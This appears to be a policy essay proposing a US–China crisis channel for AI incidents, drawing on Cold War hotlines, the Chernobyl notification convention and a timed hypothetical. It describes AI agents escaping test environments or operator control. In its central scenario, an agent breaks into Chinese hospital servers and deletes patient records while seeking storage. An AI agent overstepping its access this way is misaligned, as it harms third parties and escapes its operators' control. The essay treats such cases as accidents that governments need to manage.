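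The hotline worked best in the Six-Day War of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American spy ship, President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards it. Soviet navy ships in the area might have misread this, so Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the planes were only going to investigate. The message was short and arrived in time, and Soviet crews could see whether the planes did what Johnson said. But governments can also use a hotline to make threats, as the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, did two days later when he threatened military action if Israel did not stop fighting.

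Chinese officials have delayed or refused American calls during several crises. In May 1999, during the war over Kosovo, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The two countries had agreed on a leaders' hotline the year before, but Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call for about a week. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent roughly twelve hours trying to get senior officials to answer. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his counterpart, and Beijing refused.

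The equipment worked in all three cases. Chinese officials generally can't discuss a crisis with foreigners until the leadership has decided what to say, and refusing a call is also a way to show anger. Some Chinese officials also object that crisis lines make it safer for American forces to operate close to China, which they compare to giving a seat belt to a speeding driver.

That last objection matters less for a runaway AI agent, because the victim needs the other side's help to stop it. The need for leaders to approve every word is harder to overcome. Separating the technical message from the political one would probably help, because an official could then confirm that a warning had arrived and pass on a list of servers without saying anything about blame.

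### Who answers, and what counts as an incident

The US Treasury has led the dialogue for the Americans, and China's commerce ministry treats it as part of the trade talks. Starting there was sensible because those officials already meet often. But a trade ministry is an odd choice for handling emergencies, and the next tariff dispute could also halt the AI dialogue. In late September, Beijing had not clearly said who would take the calls on its side, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

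The national cyber emergency teams would be better placed, because they work around the clock and can understand a technical warning. Each would need a duty officer with standing permission to send a first message, acknowledge an incoming one and wake the right people. An officer who had to wait for a minister's approval would cause the same kind of delay that Prueher faced in 2001.

The reporting threshold is more contentious. At the New York talks, the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats. According to 虎嗅网, the unresolved issue is who decides which incidents qualify, and China doesn't want Washington to control the definition. China's worry is reasonable, because American officials have called Chinese AI companies themselves a national security problem. A threshold based on observable facts would avoid much of the argument. For example,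 each side could report any AI agent that its operator can't stop and that has entered a computer system in the other country. Officials could apply that rule without agreeing on whose security was at stake or what anyone intended.

A reporting threshold can also be too low. The same commentary cites a British research group that recorded 306 cases of AI systems acting outside their operators' control in July 2026, about ten a day. Officers who received ten warnings a day would soon stop reading them carefully. If one case in a hundred were serious enough to report, the channel would carry about three a month, which would give both sides regular practice without overwhelming them.

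Military mistakes are difficult to fit into the channel. A 虎嗅网 commentary recounts a CNN report that American special operations analysts used an AI chatbot in spring 2026 to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The commentary suggests that this scare led to the incident channel, because CNN published its story two days before the New York talks. The timing is suggestive, but the leaders had already agreed to a dialogue in May, and neither government has linked the scare to the channel.

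A rule about agents entering foreign computers would not cover the cargo ship, even though boarding it could have led to a fight at sea. The September summit also produced a plan for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces, and that memorandum would suit such a case better. Officials may not know at first whether an incident is civilian or military, so the two lines would need a rule for passing messages between them.

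### What Chernobyl changed

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced it on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had found radioactive dust on their shoes. By that September, governments had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which the United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed.

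The convention requires a country to notify others "forthwith" if an accident releases radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. The country must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then the likely cause, the expected course and the protective measures it has taken as this information becomes available. Each country must also name a contact that is always available, and must promptly answer requests for more information. This is a good model for an AI warning, especially because it lets a government report an accident before it understands the cause.

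The convention has a large exception for accidents with nuclear weapons, which states can choose whether to report. An AI agreement would probably need a similar exception for military and intelligence systems. The convention also lets the country that had an accident judge whether it matters to other countries. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak nuclear complex. Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report because the levels were too low to hurt people in Europe, but it instead denied that there had been an accident or that Mayak was the source.

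Other countries' instruments can detect radioactive dust, which gives the government responsible a reason to admit the release. An AI agent can be harder to trace, particularly if it has moved between rented servers in several countries. A government that expects nobody to find out has less reason to send a warning, so the nuclear precedent is somewhat too optimistic for AI.

Nuclear officials also have a common scale of severity, introduced in 1990, which runs from 0 to 7. Japan initially rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at 4, then raised it to 5 and, a month after the accident, to 7. An AI scale would need to allow for the same sort of revision. It might look like this:

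| Level | Example | First message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent escapes its test environment but stays on its developer's servers | In a monthly summary |
| 2 | An agent enters a system in the other country without causing serious disruption | Within 24 hours |
| 3 | An agent disrupts critical infrastructure there, or soon could | Within an hour |
| 4 | An agent's actions could look like the start of a military attack | At once, and on the military line too |

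The time limit for reporting an incident would start when a government learns of it. Officials who are unsure of its level should use the higher one, because downgrading an incident is much less dangerous than reporting it late.

### The message and the companies

The first message should contain what the recipient can use immediately: when the trouble started, which kinds of systems it affects, which servers the agent is using, whether the agent is still running, and when the next update will come. The sender should also say what it doesn't know. An early guess about the cause may turn out to be wrong, and the recipient may later treat the mistake as a lie.

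The recipient also has to be able to act on the message safely. Blocking a list of addresses carries little risk if hospitals don't depend on them. Installing a repair program from a rival government is riskier because it could contain a backdoor. The channel should therefore carry only information that the recipient's own engineers can apply, not software.

A forged warning could do as much harm as a missing one, for instance if a criminal posed as an American official and got China to cut off the wrong network. AI can now imitate voices well enough that recognising the caller's voice is no protection. The operators of the 1963 hotline encrypted messages with tapes of random characters, which the embassies delivered in advance and which were used only once. The same method would suit short written warnings today, and neither side would have to reveal its own encryption methods.

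Governments can't share information about an incident that companies haven't given them. California's law on frontier AI, as passed in 2025, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. China's rules give the operators of its most important networks about an hour to report a serious cyber incident. So if an American AI agent does unintended damage in China, Beijing may know about the damage many hours before Washington knows about the agent. Each frontier developer would need a security officer who must call the government within about an hour and can shut an agent down before anyone knows what went wrong.

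Companies will hesitate to make that call if the details could end up in a lawsuit or with a competitor. The nuclear convention lets a government mark information as confidential, and an AI agreement could add that a warning is not an admission of legal responsibility. No clause can stop the recipient from showing the message to its intelligence services, so the sender should assume they will read it and should leave out anything about how its companies detect intruders.

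After each serious incident, the sender could provide a short report within 30 days on the cause and what the company has changed, which would make the next warning believable. Regular tests are also useful, but experience with the 2013 phone line to Moscow showed that they don't replace real messages.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose an American company's AI agent is looking for cheap storage space for a customer. It gets into the servers of a Chinese firm that hosts the records of 60 hospitals and starts deleting files to make room. It is 2 a.m. in Beijing and 1 p.m. the previous day in Washington. In this scenario, the two countries already have an incident channel, and both have used it before.

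| Hours since the start | In China | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Patient records disappear and hospital staff switch to paper | The agent appears to be working normally |
| 1 | The hosting firm reports the failure to the authorities | Nobody has noticed anything |
| 2 | The emergency team traces the traffic to American servers | An automatic alert warns the company about unusual activity |
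| 3 | Analysts tell the leadership that it may be a state attack | An engineer finds Chinese addresses in the agent's records and stops most of its copies |
| 4 | Leaders ask for possible responses | The company's security officer calls the government |
| 5 | The duty officer receives a warning and confirms it | The duty officer sends the warning, with a list of servers |
| 6 | Engineers block the servers and the deletions stop | The company confirms that it has stopped the last copies |
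| 8 | Hospitals start to restore records from backups | A second message explains what the agent was doing |

At hour 3, Beijing has good reason to be suspicious because the traffic comes from the United States, has hit dozens of hospitals at once, and began in the middle of the night. Without a warning, the leadership might order its hackers to use their existing access to an American power company. Washington, which would not yet know about the agent, would then see what looked like an unprovoked Chinese attack.

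A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the warning could change. Say that Chinese analysts at hour 3 put the chance of a deliberate attack at 40%. They believe that after a real accident, Washington would send a warning by hour 5 in 60% of cases. They also believe that an American government that had ordered an attack would send a false warning 20% of the time, as cover. Once a warning arrives, the chance of an attack is

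$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.2}{0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.6} \approx 18\%$$

Beijing can then test the list of servers by blocking them. Suppose blocking would stop the damage in 90% of accidents but in only 20% of attacks, because real attackers would keep other ways in. If it works at hour 6, the probability that this was an attack falls to about 5%. The warning reassures Beijing mostly because Chinese engineers can check it for themselves, as Soviet crews could check Johnson's message about the planes.

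But if no warning arrives by hour 5, the chance of an attack rises to

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 57\%$$

A working channel has the awkward side effect of making silence look suspicious, because Beijing has come to expect warnings. This is true even if the warning is missing only because the company's engineer was at lunch. If Washington were known to be so slow that it sent timely warnings after only 20% of accidents, Beijing would learn nothing from a warning or its absence, and the figure would stay at 40%.

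The remedy is to let the victim ask first. At hour 2 the Chinese duty officer could send the American servers' addresses and ask what they are doing. Washington could reply that it doesn't know yet and is calling the companies that own them. That reply would prove little, but the calls would get the security officer working on the problem about two hours sooner.

### Why a government might delay, lie or disbelieve

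The most innocent reason for delay is uncertainty. At hour 4, American officials would want to know whether the agent belonged to the company or was part of a secret operation by one of their own agencies, and the agency might take a while to answer. The company's lawyers would prefer to say nothing until they had the facts.

Embarrassment also affects whether a government admits an accident. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that admitting one causes 2 units of embarrassment, while hiding it causes 5 if the truth comes out and none otherwise. The government does better by admitting the accident only if the chance of exposure is above 40%. A Chinese emergency team that can trace the traffic within two hours raises that chance considerably. Good forensic work by the victim therefore encourages the other side to be honest, so each government has a reason to invest in forensics even if it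 trusts the channel.

Governments have also passed off spying as an accident. After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, the United States said a weather research aircraft had strayed off course. Khrushchev then revealed that the pilot was alive and in Soviet custody. In February 2023, China said its balloon over the United States was a civilian weather airship blown off course. American officials were confident it was a surveillance balloon, but some later thought the wind really had changed its route. An intelligence service that lost control of an AI agent might tell a similar half-truth, reporting the accident correctly but blaming a private company.

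Such a message could still be useful. Hospitals need the list of servers no matter who owned the agent, and the warning would be accurate about what matters most at hour 5, which is that nobody had ordered an attack on them. But if the lie came out later, Beijing would be less likely to believe the next warning, even if it were true.

The Belgrade bombing shows that a true explanation can be disbelieved. The United States said it had used an outdated map and mistaken the Chinese embassy for a Yugoslav military supply office. Thomas Pickering, a senior American diplomat, went to Beijing in June 1999 to explain this, but the Chinese government was unconvinced because it seemed incredible that the world's best-equipped armed forces could make such a simple error. Beijing might react the same way if Washington said that one of the world's most capable AI models had wiped hospital records while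 looking for storage space.

The United States later agreed to pay $28 million for the damage to the embassy, on top of $4.5 million for the injured and the families of the dead. Paying compensation doesn't prove that an act was unintended, but compensation and a visible change in how the company runs its agents would cost more than a false apology. Both would come too late to help at hour 5, when Beijing could rely only on the message, its own engineers' findings and its experience with earlier warnings.

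Beijing might also believe the warning but not say so. Public anger at an American attack could help it in a dispute over chips, and a government that had already blamed the NSA on television would find it hard to retract the accusation. The two sides could agree to make no public accusations for the first 24 hours, although a government whose hospitals had stopped working would be under great pressure to speak sooner.
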